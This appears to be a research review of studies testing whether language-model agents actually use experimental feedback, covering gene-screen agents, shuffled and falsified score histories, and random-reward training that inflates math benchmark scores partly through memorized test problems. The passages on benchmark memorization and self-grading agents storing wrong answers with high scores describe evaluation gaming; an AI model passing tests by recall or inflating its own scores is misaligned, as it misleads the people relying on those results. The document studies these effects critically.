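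The comparison with shuffled results is less decisive than Gupta and colleagues suggest when they write that such models "fail to perform in-context experimental design". Their table of results has no margins of error. Claude chose the first batch before seeing any results, so feedback could influence only four of the five batches, compared with 29 of 30 in the control that Roohani and colleagues ran with the same Claude model on the same IFNG screen. Gupta and colleagues also could not reproduce the agent's original scores. On Sanchez, Claude found about half as many hits as in the earlier study and did no better than random choice, so neither its prior nor the feedback helped there.

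The model could also have chosen different genes and still found the same number of hits. Outside biology, *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) found that reassigning scores among the settings a model had tried changed its next proposal in every case tested. But a model that relied on shuffled results should have chosen the wrong genes and found fewer hits. Claude didn't find fewer on average, so the results probably influenced its choices only weakly, if at all.

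### Ten rounds with a newer model

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotechnology company Owkin came to the opposite conclusion in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026). They used data from Cell Painting, in which fluorescent dyes stain different parts of a cell and software measures thousands of features of the images, such as the average brightness of a dye in the nucleus. The agent had to find genes whose loss significantly changed a given feature.

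Wainrib and colleagues tested ten features and repeated each search ten times. In each search, the agent chose ten batches of 100 genes from about 8,000, of which only 1–2% were hits. The agent without feedback saw which genes it had already tested but not their results, so it is an example of arm B in the four-arm scheme. For the shuffled arm, software randomly reassigned the hit and miss labels within each batch, so the agent still saw the correct number of hits per round.

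| Method | Average hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process with true results | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with true results | 29.3 |
| Richer Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with true results | 31.4 |

The simpler agent's lead of 18.3 hits over random choice splits into parts:

- prior: 20.4 − 11.0 = 9.4
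- adding shuffled results: 18.4 − 20.4 = −2.0
- information effect: 29.3 − 18.4 = 10.9

Measured against no results at all, true results added 8.9 hits. The prior and the feedback therefore contributed about equally.

The abstract that Wainrib and colleagues presented at the ICML conference gives a larger difference of 13.0, which is the richer agent's score with true results minus the simpler agent's score with shuffled results (31.4 − 18.4). This difference includes more than the effect of shuffling, because the richer agent also sees which other image features each gene affected and keeps a running list of hypotheses. Wainrib and colleagues never gave the richer agent shuffled results, so the matched comparison uses the simpler agent in both conditions and gives a difference of 10.9.

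True results led to more hits than shuffled ones on all ten features. If the two were equally useful, the chance of all ten differences pointing the same way would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002. That is the smallest p-value the test can give with ten features, and correcting for multiple comparisons raises it to the reported 0.003. The advantage ranges from 3.5 to 30.6 hits per feature, and four features account for 72% of the total.

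### How false hits mislead the search

Suppose a batch of 100 genes contains five hits. After a shuffle, each of the five hit labels has a 5% chance of landing on a real hit, so on average only 0.25 of them do. Nearly all the hit labels mark genes with no effect. A model that relies on these labels will fill its next batch with related genes, even though its prior alone would have led it to better ones.

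Harm from shuffled results widens the gap between the true and shuffled arms, so a no-feedback arm is needed to separate that harm from the benefit of true results. In the Owkin study, the gap was 10.9 hits, of which 8.9 were benefit from true results and 2.0 were harm from false ones. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that shuffled feedback harms performance, but the average drop of 2.0 hits was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Shuffling lowered the hit count by 26% to 41% on four features and made little difference on average to the other six.

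The no-feedback arm also has a weakness, because its prompt was different. The prompt for the agent with feedback named particular gene families to consider, such as the CHD, TAF and POLR families, while the no-feedback prompt gave only broad categories such as "transcription machinery". In the published example runs, the agent with feedback found eight hits in the first round, before it had seen any results, and three of them came from those three families. The agent without feedback found five. One run of each is weak evidence, and different opening instructions would not easily explain why the gap between the two agents widened steadily over later rounds. Still, some of the 8.9 may come from the instructions. The shuffled arm avoids this problem because it used the same approach and prompt structure as the true-feedback arm. The two controls have different weaknesses, and both point to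 a substantial effect.

Wainrib and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the p-values along with the labels printed beside them. If they left the p-values in place, the shuffled prompt still contained the true results, and the agent may have done better than it would have without them.

### Name prefixes of successful genes

The prompt supplied part of the reasoning from earlier hits to which genes to test next. After each round, the software took up to four letters from the start of each successful gene's name, counted how often each prefix occurred, and added the five most frequent to the prompt. The instructions also told the model to look for genes with names similar to the successful ones and to test other members of their families.

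Following up relatives of earlier hits helped in one run. Among the gene families listed in its round-by-round record, the agent tested 173 genes in rounds after their family's first hit. Nine of them (5.2%) were hits, compared with 1.9% of all genes in the screen.

The agent also made connections that it couldn't have drawn from gene-name prefixes. In round six of the same run, the gene TRIM28 was a hit. The agent took this as a sign that the cell's system for tagging and destroying proteins was involved, and its next batch contained six hits, including CUL3, RBX1 and PSMC2, which belong to that system but have different names. However, the agent without feedback also found PSMC2, so it is hard to say how many of these hits depended on the results.

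Here the model recalls which genes belong to a system and uses the results to decide which system to search. This meets the causal definition of learning from feedback, since different results would lead it to choose different genes, but it depends heavily on the model's stored knowledge of biology.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6

Wainrib and colleagues ran the same comparison with the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got a very different result.

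| | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits without results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Hits with true results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Invalid gene names without results | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| Invalid gene names with true results | 45.3% | 9.1% |

True results added 1.7 hits for Sonnet 4.5, which was not significant, and 8.9 for Sonnet 4.6. (The abstract gives the first figure as 0.8, which doesn't match the averages in the paper.) Wainrib and colleagues propose that a model must reach a threshold of capability before it can learn from experimental feedback. That would help explain why Gupta and colleagues found no effect when they shuffled results for older and smaller models.

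The invalid names suggest a more specific explanation. Most were real genes from sensible families, but they weren't on the experiment's gene list. The software replaced invalid names with random genes, so nearly half of the genes Sonnet 4.5 tested with feedback were chosen at random.

Random genes produce about 11 hits per 1,000 tests. If 453 of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 tests were random, they would account for about 5 of its 21.8 hits. Its 547 valid choices would account for the other 16.8, a success rate of 3.1%. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 also gives 3.1%. By this rough estimate, Sonnet 4.5's valid choices succeeded about as often as Sonnet 4.6's, but it made far fewer of them.

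The estimate is somewhat too favorable to Sonnet 4.5. The model's share of invalid names rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth, so its valid choices came disproportionately from the early rounds, when the most obvious hits were still available. But feedback also raised its overall share of invalid names from 33% to 45%, perhaps because the results prompted it to name unlisted relatives of successful genes. If so, Sonnet 4.5 was responding to the feedback in a way that the hit count couldn't measure.

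Sonnet 4.6 clearly benefited more from the same kind of feedback, which supports the idea that capability matters, but comparing two models can't show whether the benefit appears suddenly at a threshold or grows gradually. As Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge, the upgrade also changed the model's biological knowledge, its reasoning, and how reliably it follows instructions. They also didn't test Sonnet 4.5 with shuffled results. And if Roohani and colleagues are right that the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited from results over 30 rounds, there can't be a threshold between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. One way to separate the explanations would be to have software reject each invalid name and ask Sonnet 4.5 for another until the batch was full.

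### Removing the results for five models

Edwards and colleagues, at the biotechnology company Genentech, ran a simpler test on more models. They used 20 CRISPR screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. In one condition, the model saw which of its earlier genes were hits. In the other, it saw only their names. They left the hit labels out instead of shuffling them, so no false hits could mislead the model. The scores below are the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice. The last column shows how much of each model's lead over random choice remained without the labels.

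| Model | With results | Without results | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 91% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 80% |

All five models did better with results. They ran on the same 20 screens, so these aren't five independent confirmations, but they extend the finding beyond Claude. The gains were similar, between 0.28 and 0.35, even though the models' overall scores differed widely. If a model needs some minimum capability to benefit from results, all five have it, and more capability doesn't seem to increase the gain.

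The prior accounts for far more of the lead here than in the Owkin study, where only 51% of the lead remained without results. One likely reason is that scientists have written much more about, for example, which genes protect cells from a drug than about which genes change the brightness of a dye in the nucleus. The screens also date from after 2021, so the language models may have seen the published results in training. Recalling those results would raise both scores and leave less room for feedback to improve them.

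The prompts may matter too. The Owkin prompt included an instruction for the model to exploit its successes. Edwards and colleagues' published example prompt lists the earlier hits without an instruction to build on them, and it restricts the model to using only its knowledge of biology. A model that followed this restriction literally would ignore the results.

The results contained more useful information than Gemini used. Edwards and colleagues trained a small network on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes based on results. When this network replaced Gemini after three rounds, the score was 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone.

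Repeated feedback may add even less in other laboratory tasks. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) had Claude Opus 5 adjust a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins, with 96 new measurements in each of six rounds. They detected no benefit from revising the program every round compared with taking the model's advice once at the start, but the study was not precise enough to show that the two were equivalent.

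### A loop that passes the test without a language model

If performance differs between true and shuffled results, something in the loop uses the results, but it may not be the language model. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CADS* by removing the model.

The simulated screen covered 18,159 genes and gave noisy readings. A gene counted as a discovery only after repeated readings had given strong evidence for it. The language model proposed new genes, and a random draw filled any places it left empty. A fixed rule used the remaining readings to remeasure genes that had scored high. When random draws replaced the language model, the loop made an average of 2.60 discoveries with true readings and none with shuffled or withheld ones. The loop passed the feedback test without the language model because the remeasuring rule used the readings.

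The baseline for judging an added language model is therefore 2.60, not zero. Qwen2.5 7B raised the average to 2.95, a difference well within the noise, and Llama 3.1 8B raised it to 5.40. Counting the discoveries that began with a model's proposal would have been misleading, because Qwen's proposals led to 2.15 of the 2.95, but random draws in their place would have found most of the same number. The best result, 12.65, came from a list of genes ranked by how much five other cancer cell lines depend on them. That list uses only prior knowledge and does not change with the readings.

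These were small models on one simulated screen, and the counts were low because the budget was only 480 readings. The objection applies only partly to the Owkin agent, whose software had no rule that chose genes from the results. But the agent's list of successful prefixes comes close to being such a rule. A short program could test the remaining genes with those prefixes, without a language model. Running it with true and with shuffled labels would show how much of the 10.9-hit effect a simple rule can reproduce, and how much requires a model with knowledge of which genes work together.

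## Swapping the recorded scores of past actions

Most of the gene-screen studies judged an agent by its hits after several rounds. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed one feature of a saved history, kept the rest fixed and looked at the model's next decision. Each record in these histories has an action's name, its score and a position in the list, and a model might be responding to any of the three.

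### Three edits to a two-line history

Suppose the history lists strategy A first, with a score of 0.9, and strategy B second, with a score of 0.1. A model that then chooses A may be following the scores, but it may also just prefer the name "A" or repeat whichever strategy comes first. Xu and colleagues edit the history in ways that separate these three explanations.

Score reassignment swaps the scores, giving A 0.1 and B 0.9. Pair transport moves each strategy together with its score, so B comes first with its 0.1. Consistent renaming changes the names in both the history and the menu of options, here by swapping A and B. The table shows which strategy a model with each habit would choose, identified by its original name.

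| History | Follows the scores | Prefers the name "A" | Repeats the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | A |
| Scores swapped | B | A | A |
| Intact pairs moved | A | A | B |
| Names exchanged | A | B | A |

In the last row, a model that follows the scores picks the option now labeled "B", which is still the strategy that scored 0.9. Each habit changes which strategy the model chooses under exactly one of the edits. The renaming has to cover both the menu and the history, because renaming only the history would attach the 0.9 to a different option, which has the same effect as swapping the scores.

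### Random variation between calls

When Xu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an empty history, about a quarter of its choices changed between identical prompts. In their later experiments, they therefore called the model twice on each version of a history and corrected for this variation:

T = disagreement between versions − ½ × (disagreement within version 1 + disagreement within version 2)

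In the planning experiment described below, choices made from true and swapped scores disagreed 99.0% of the time. Repeated calls disagreed with each other 31.2% of the time with true scores and 25.0% with swapped ones. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 28.1%, from 99.0% gives a corrected response of about 0.71. Moving action-score pairs without separating them gave a raw disagreement of 29.2%, but nearly all of that was random variation, and the corrected response was 0.03.

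With the correction, a small shift in behavior gives a very small T. If a model chooses A every time with one history and 90% of the time with another, T averages 0.01. A value near zero therefore rules out a large change in behavior but not a slight one.

### Equal accuracy with different responses

A standard accuracy test cannot show which part of a history a system uses. For any fixed set of test questions, a table of a model's stored answers is exactly as accurate as the model, but the table's answers stay the same when the history changes.

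Xu and colleagues also found such a difference between two small trained systems that were not language models. Both learned to pick the action with the highest total score from 32 records. One used the sum of each action's scores. The other was a recurrent network, which reads the records one at a time and updates an internal state. The two systems made identical choices on 96 new histories.

Moving intact pairs never changed the choices of the system that used sums, but it changed between 54% and 80% of the recurrent network's choices, depending on the training run. The totals stayed the same, so the network must have been relying on the order of the records. During training, the eight records for each action had always appeared together, and nothing had penalized the network for relying on that grouping.

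### GPT-6 Astra follows the average score

The main test used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. Astra chose among four strategies for selecting training examples for a simple classifier, which then predicted whether a tumor was malignant or whether a wine was highly rated. Each of the 192 histories listed 24 earlier choices with their scores and included all four strategies. The table gives the corrected response to each edit.

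| Edit | Readable names | Opaque names |
|---|---|---|
| Scores swapped among records | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Intact pairs moved | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Names changed in history and menu | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Names changed in history only | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Swapping the scores and moving the action-score pairs used the same rearrangement, so the scores appeared in the same order in both conditions. Only the actions beside them differed, and this changed most of Astra's choices.

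Repeated calls always agreed in these conditions, so 0.807 is the share of choices that changed, or 155 of 192. In every history, Astra chose the action with the highest average score both before and after the swap. In the other 37 histories, the swap left the same action with the highest average, so the unchanged choices don't show that Astra ignored the scores. A program that always chose the action with the highest average would also have scored 0.807.

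How often a model changes its choices after the swap thus depends on the histories as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol changed only 32.5% of its choices on a different set of 192 histories, but the swap had changed which action had the best average score in only 72 of them. Sol switched about 83% of the time in those 72 histories and less than 1% of the time in the other 120.

This is clear evidence that a model's choices can shift toward actions with better recorded scores. Whether that helps depends on how well the scores predict future results. In the GPT-5.6 experiments, models given true histories did slightly worse than a fixed mixed strategy.

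Chan and Mora Jimenez tested a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as it adjusted twelve settings for networks that simulate physical equations. Swapping the scores changed its next proposal by about as much as switching one of the settings to another category. Rewriting the same scores in scientific notation changed more characters in the prompt but had no effect beyond the usual variation between calls. The test does not show that the new proposals were sensible.

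### Weaker separation in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, was less consistent. With the original action names, swapping scores changed 24.6% of its choices and moving intact pairs changed 15.4%. With opaque codes, the figures were 30.5% and 36.1%, so the order of the records affected its choices at least as much as the scores did. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that rewards had only a weak effect on which programs a 9-billion-parameter model repeated.

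The comparison with Astra does not show that size is responsible, because Qwen answered without a reasoning stage and saw different histories. Xu and colleagues also caution against ranking models across these tests.

The software that manages a model's memory may be sensitive to the order of records even when the model isn't. In another experiment, the software kept only the last 16 of 32 records, so loading the same records in a different order changed which ones it kept. Astra's corrected response to the new order was 0.570.

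Many agents store written summaries of lessons instead of individual results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* that agents relied heavily on raw records of past attempts, while corrupting or replacing the summaries often made little difference. Astra's strong reliance on a list of scores may therefore not carry over to summaries.

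### False scores despite new experiments

Xu and colleagues next let Astra run its own experiments. Each of 48 tasks offered 96 ways to build a classifier, and the history gave scores for eight of them. Astra tested three more, received each result before choosing the next, and then submitted one of the options it had a score for. The final score came from data that Astra was never given.

They compared Astra with two simple policies. One, random search, tested three new options at random and submitted the option with the highest displayed score. The other ran no experiments and submitted the option with the highest score in the history.

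| History | Astra | Random search | No experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.618 | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| Scores swapped | 0.359 | 0.443 | 0.342 |
| Intact pairs moved | 0.617 | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| Names changed consistently | 0.619 | 0.610 | 0.594 |

A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that assigned every case a 50% probability would score 0.5. With swapped scores, Astra's submissions therefore did worse on average than the classifier that always assigned 50%. The drop of 0.259 is much larger than random variation would explain (97.5% confidence interval 0.190 to 0.330).

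With a false history, Astra gained only 0.017 from its three experiments compared with running none, even though all the new results were accurate. Three random experiments gained 0.101.

The rules made the false scores hard to correct. Astra could test only untried options, so it could not retest an option from the history, but it could still submit one based on its recorded score. It probably did so often, since two runs from the same false history submitted the same option 94% of the time, even though their third experiments differed 35% of the time.

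Random search also relied on the highest displayed score. It probably did better because it tested a wider range of options, some of which scored higher than the top false score. If Astra chose options similar to the ones with false high scores, it would have been less likely to find a better one.

Trusting the log was reasonable at first, since the prompt was the same in every condition and gave no special reason to doubt it. But Astra could have checked the log indirectly by testing an option that differed in one minor setting from the one with the best recorded score. A much lower score would have suggested that the record was wrong.

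This failure does not mean that models generally underweight new results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models overreacted to new data compared with a rational agent. In the planning experiment, the new data was about other options, so even a strong reaction to it might have left the false record in place.

A fairer test of whether Astra can correct false scores would let it repeat old measurements. Models differ greatly in how often they do this. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements each in a simulated search for good proteins. On an artificial set of candidates, repeats made up 14% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's measurements, 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 94% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. None of the scores were falsified, so the study does not show which models would notice a false record.

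### Debugging with false test results

Astra recovered better when it could inspect the options. Xu and colleagues gave it 24 small Python bugs, each with twelve candidate patches and recorded test results for four of those patches. Astra could read all the code, run three tests and then submit a patch.

Swapping the recorded results changed the first patch that Astra tested in 60.4% of comparisons but changed its final submission in only 16.7%. The average share of hidden tests passed fell from 1.000 to 0.875, equivalent to failing three of the 24 tasks completely. The size of this loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.292. Moving patches together with their results, or renaming the patches, changed no final submissions.

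Being able to read the code probably helped Astra recover, just as it may have weakened the effect of the reversed rewards in Kwon's study. But Astra might have solved every task without any history. The experiment had no condition with an empty history, so it cannot show whether the true scores were useful.

False scores can arise without tampering. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that agents grading their own work can store wrong answers with high scores and later reuse them as good examples.

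Adding a correction to the prompt may not remove the influence of the original error. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested models on statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In a control version, Thursday was the day of a different event. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" were roughly 2 to 10 times higher with the withdrawn statement than in the control.

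### Scores against a strong expectation

Few people would know in advance which of Astra's four sampling strategies works best on a small set of wine data. Astra probably had not learned a firm answer in training either, so these experiments did not test feedback against a strong memory. There was a slight sign that action names mattered when the scores were removed. In that condition, renaming the actions consistently gave a corrected response of 0.125 for readable names and about zero for opaque ones.

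In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) created a stronger conflict. Models repeatedly chose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, labeled "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, the best and worst options swapped labels. The table gives the regret on a clothing-recommendation task, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst.

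| Model | Random codes | Accurate labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

OLMo chose the worst option every time, but it never tried the others, so it had no higher reward to compare with the 25 it received. When all the rewards were negative, the models explored much more, perhaps because a negative number looks bad even without a comparison. So the misleading labels did much of their harm by keeping the models from collecting contrary evidence. Astra's histories, by contrast, already included scores for all four sampling strategies.

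Gemini's resistance to misleading labels was also limited. The words "Highest" and "Lowest" had little effect on it, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the misleading labels were descriptions of clothing that it could evaluate using general knowledge.

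## Random rewards in training and memorized mathematics problems

The feedback in this case changes the model's weights, so this is not in-context learning. The case is relevant because researchers tested directly for recall. Scores on well-known mathematics tests rose in a way that looked like learning from rewards, partly because the model had already memorized the tests.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem and software compares each final result with the known one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. Most of the studies below used an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group:

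A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. If a coin toss sets the rewards instead, A averages zero for right and wrong answers alike, so training should leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that it didn't. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on one set of problems and tested it on another, the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran similar experiments on a general Qwen model and on Llama. The table gives the starting accuracy on MATH-500 and the change in percentage points after training. The first column comes from Shao's study and the other two from *Mirage or Method?*

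| What earned a reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 49.4% | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Incorrect answers | +24.1 | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Random answers | +21.4 | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Answers in the required format | +13.8 | +14.5 | −1.0 |

The incorrect rewards in Shao's study are milder than reversed feedback. The software rewarded only answers that matched the model's most common wrong answer, and Shao and colleagues note that such answers are often close to the correct one and come from largely correct reasoning.

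These results cast doubt on other work, because many teams had tested new kinds of reward mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues reran two such methods, one that used majority votes as the answer key and one that trained on a single problem. Both produced large gains in Qwen but often none in other models.

One result in the study already suggested that the model might be recalling memorized solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's training data ended, the weak and false rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

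### Completing a problem from its first part

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested directly for recall in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI 2026). They gave the model only the first part of each test problem and had it continue the text by always choosing the most probable next token. They then measured how often it reproduced the rest of the problem exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

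One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. Llama completed the same text with a different question, about divisors.

The table shows how often each model completed a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
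|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The later problems, from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, serve as the control. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it should have completed some of them too.

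When shown only 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. In Shao's study, the same Qwen model scored 49.4% before training when given the whole problem. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model could already do much better than its starting score in Shao's study.

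Wu and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to the official chat template, the standard text added around each message to mark who is speaking. The base model had not learned to work with this template, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they used it. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it got without the template.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

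Wu and colleagues then built a generator, RandomCalculation, to produce problems that no model could have memorized. It joins the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes with one to twenty arithmetic operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones.

The answers often run to many decimal places, so a model would rarely get one exactly right. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. With a for the model's answer and b for the true one, the reward is

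r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 200, an answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 202 earns about 0.5.

True rewards raised performance steadily, until the trained model's typical answer beat the best of 16 answers from the original model. This is a strict version of the comparison in which the original model gets extra tries, because the trained model had only one. Two runs with random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which were higher for worse answers, made performance collapse. Informative rewards therefore do change the weights in the direction they favor, even when that makes the answers worse.

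Wu and colleagues conclude that these results rule out strong mathematical ability as the reason random rewards help. That conclusion is too strong, because the fresh problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They are long calculations with awkward decimals, and the model was trained on them with a different reward. Two runs with random rewards are also very few for a procedure this erratic. A closer comparison would be to train one model with random rewards on ordinary problems, then test it on MATH-500 and on new problems of the same type and difficulty.

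*Mirage or Method?* offers evidence against the conclusion. It used tasks from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on stored knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama could complete any truncated problems from the benchmark's Operation category, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score there from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On other tasks, where the models started out weak, random rewards mostly failed to help or did harm. The paper concludes that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test.

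The models may have improved on KOR-Bench partly by learning how to format their answers. Llama scored 68.8% when rewarded for format alone, almost exactly its score with random rewards. Qwen scored 37.2% with format rewards, so format accounts for less of its gain.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues had a different explanation from the start: training strengthens useful habits the model already has. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although nothing ran the code, so the model had to make up the code's output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

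If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have produced

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%

or about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. The estimate assumes that problems the model used to answer in words are no harder than the others. Shao and colleagues' own breakdown, averaged over several rewards, attributes 58% of the gain to problems on which the model switched from words to code.

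They also changed the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, but the same opening cut Llama's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Withholding rewards from answers that contained code removed the benefit of format rewards but did not reduce the MATH-500 gain from incorrect rewards, so code can't be the only habit involved.

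*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note from the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random-reward training did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven papers on reinforcement learning with standard evaluations of the same models and found that most had understated the starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated original.

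It is hard to tell whether these results come from memory or habit, because a better prompt could make either one easier to use. Changing the problems helps to separate the two. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. But when they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped reasoning in code. The habit of reasoning in code therefore involves more than stored answers, but familiar wording seems to trigger it.

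### An artefact of the training algorithm

To explain how random rewards could strengthen any behavior, Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach the limit in either direction, at 0.4 or 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies. On balance, random rewards then push likely tokens up. In Shao's experiments, the reliable gain disappeared without clipping.

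Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a problem with no language model, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start. On mathematics problems, GRPO raised Qwen's performance with one random seed and lowered it with another, while two algorithms without the bias left it roughly unchanged.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. They argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

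They also report that a stronger Llama model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, though training later broke down. They take this as evidence that contamination does not explain such gains. But by their own account, both the original Llama and R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the improvement could still involve recall. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen model, probably also contaminated, did not gain in the same way, so contamination is not enough to produce the gains.

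### Replies and replications in 2026

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, defend the memory account. They repeated the completion test and found the same signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They also gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B truncated versions of problems that it solved only after training with uninformative rewards. The training had made it better at completing and answering the truncated problems from MATH-500, but not those from LiveMathBench. Better reasoning would not help a model reproduce the missing half of a question, so this is good evidence that the training made memories easier to retrieve.

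Yan and colleagues' attempt to measure how many answers depend on memory is less convincing. They took 128 MATH-500 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. A detector flagged 79 of them as likely memorized, and damping 50 internal units on those 79 made 19 of the 128 answers wrong. Accuracy on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 did not change, but the detector flagged nothing on those tests, so the damping was never applied there. They also treat any problem that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they want to prove. Damping 50 randomly chosen units on the same 79 problems would show how many answers become wrong regardless of which units are damped.

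Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the clearest evidence that random rewards can help without leaked answers. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training with random rewards, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One version scored 13.5% before random-reward training. Afterwards, four of its eight runs scored between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average gain across all eight was 26.8 points, which implies that the other four hardly changed on average. Results also varied widely between versions. Only three of the twelve from that stage gained more than 10 points on average, and at least one lost nearly 12.

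In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the training prompts contained no problems, the model can't have been retrieving answers to them. It may have learned to reason more consistently, or only to put its answer in the place the grader checks, and Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be superficial. Regrading the original answers with software that accepts any layout would help to settle this.

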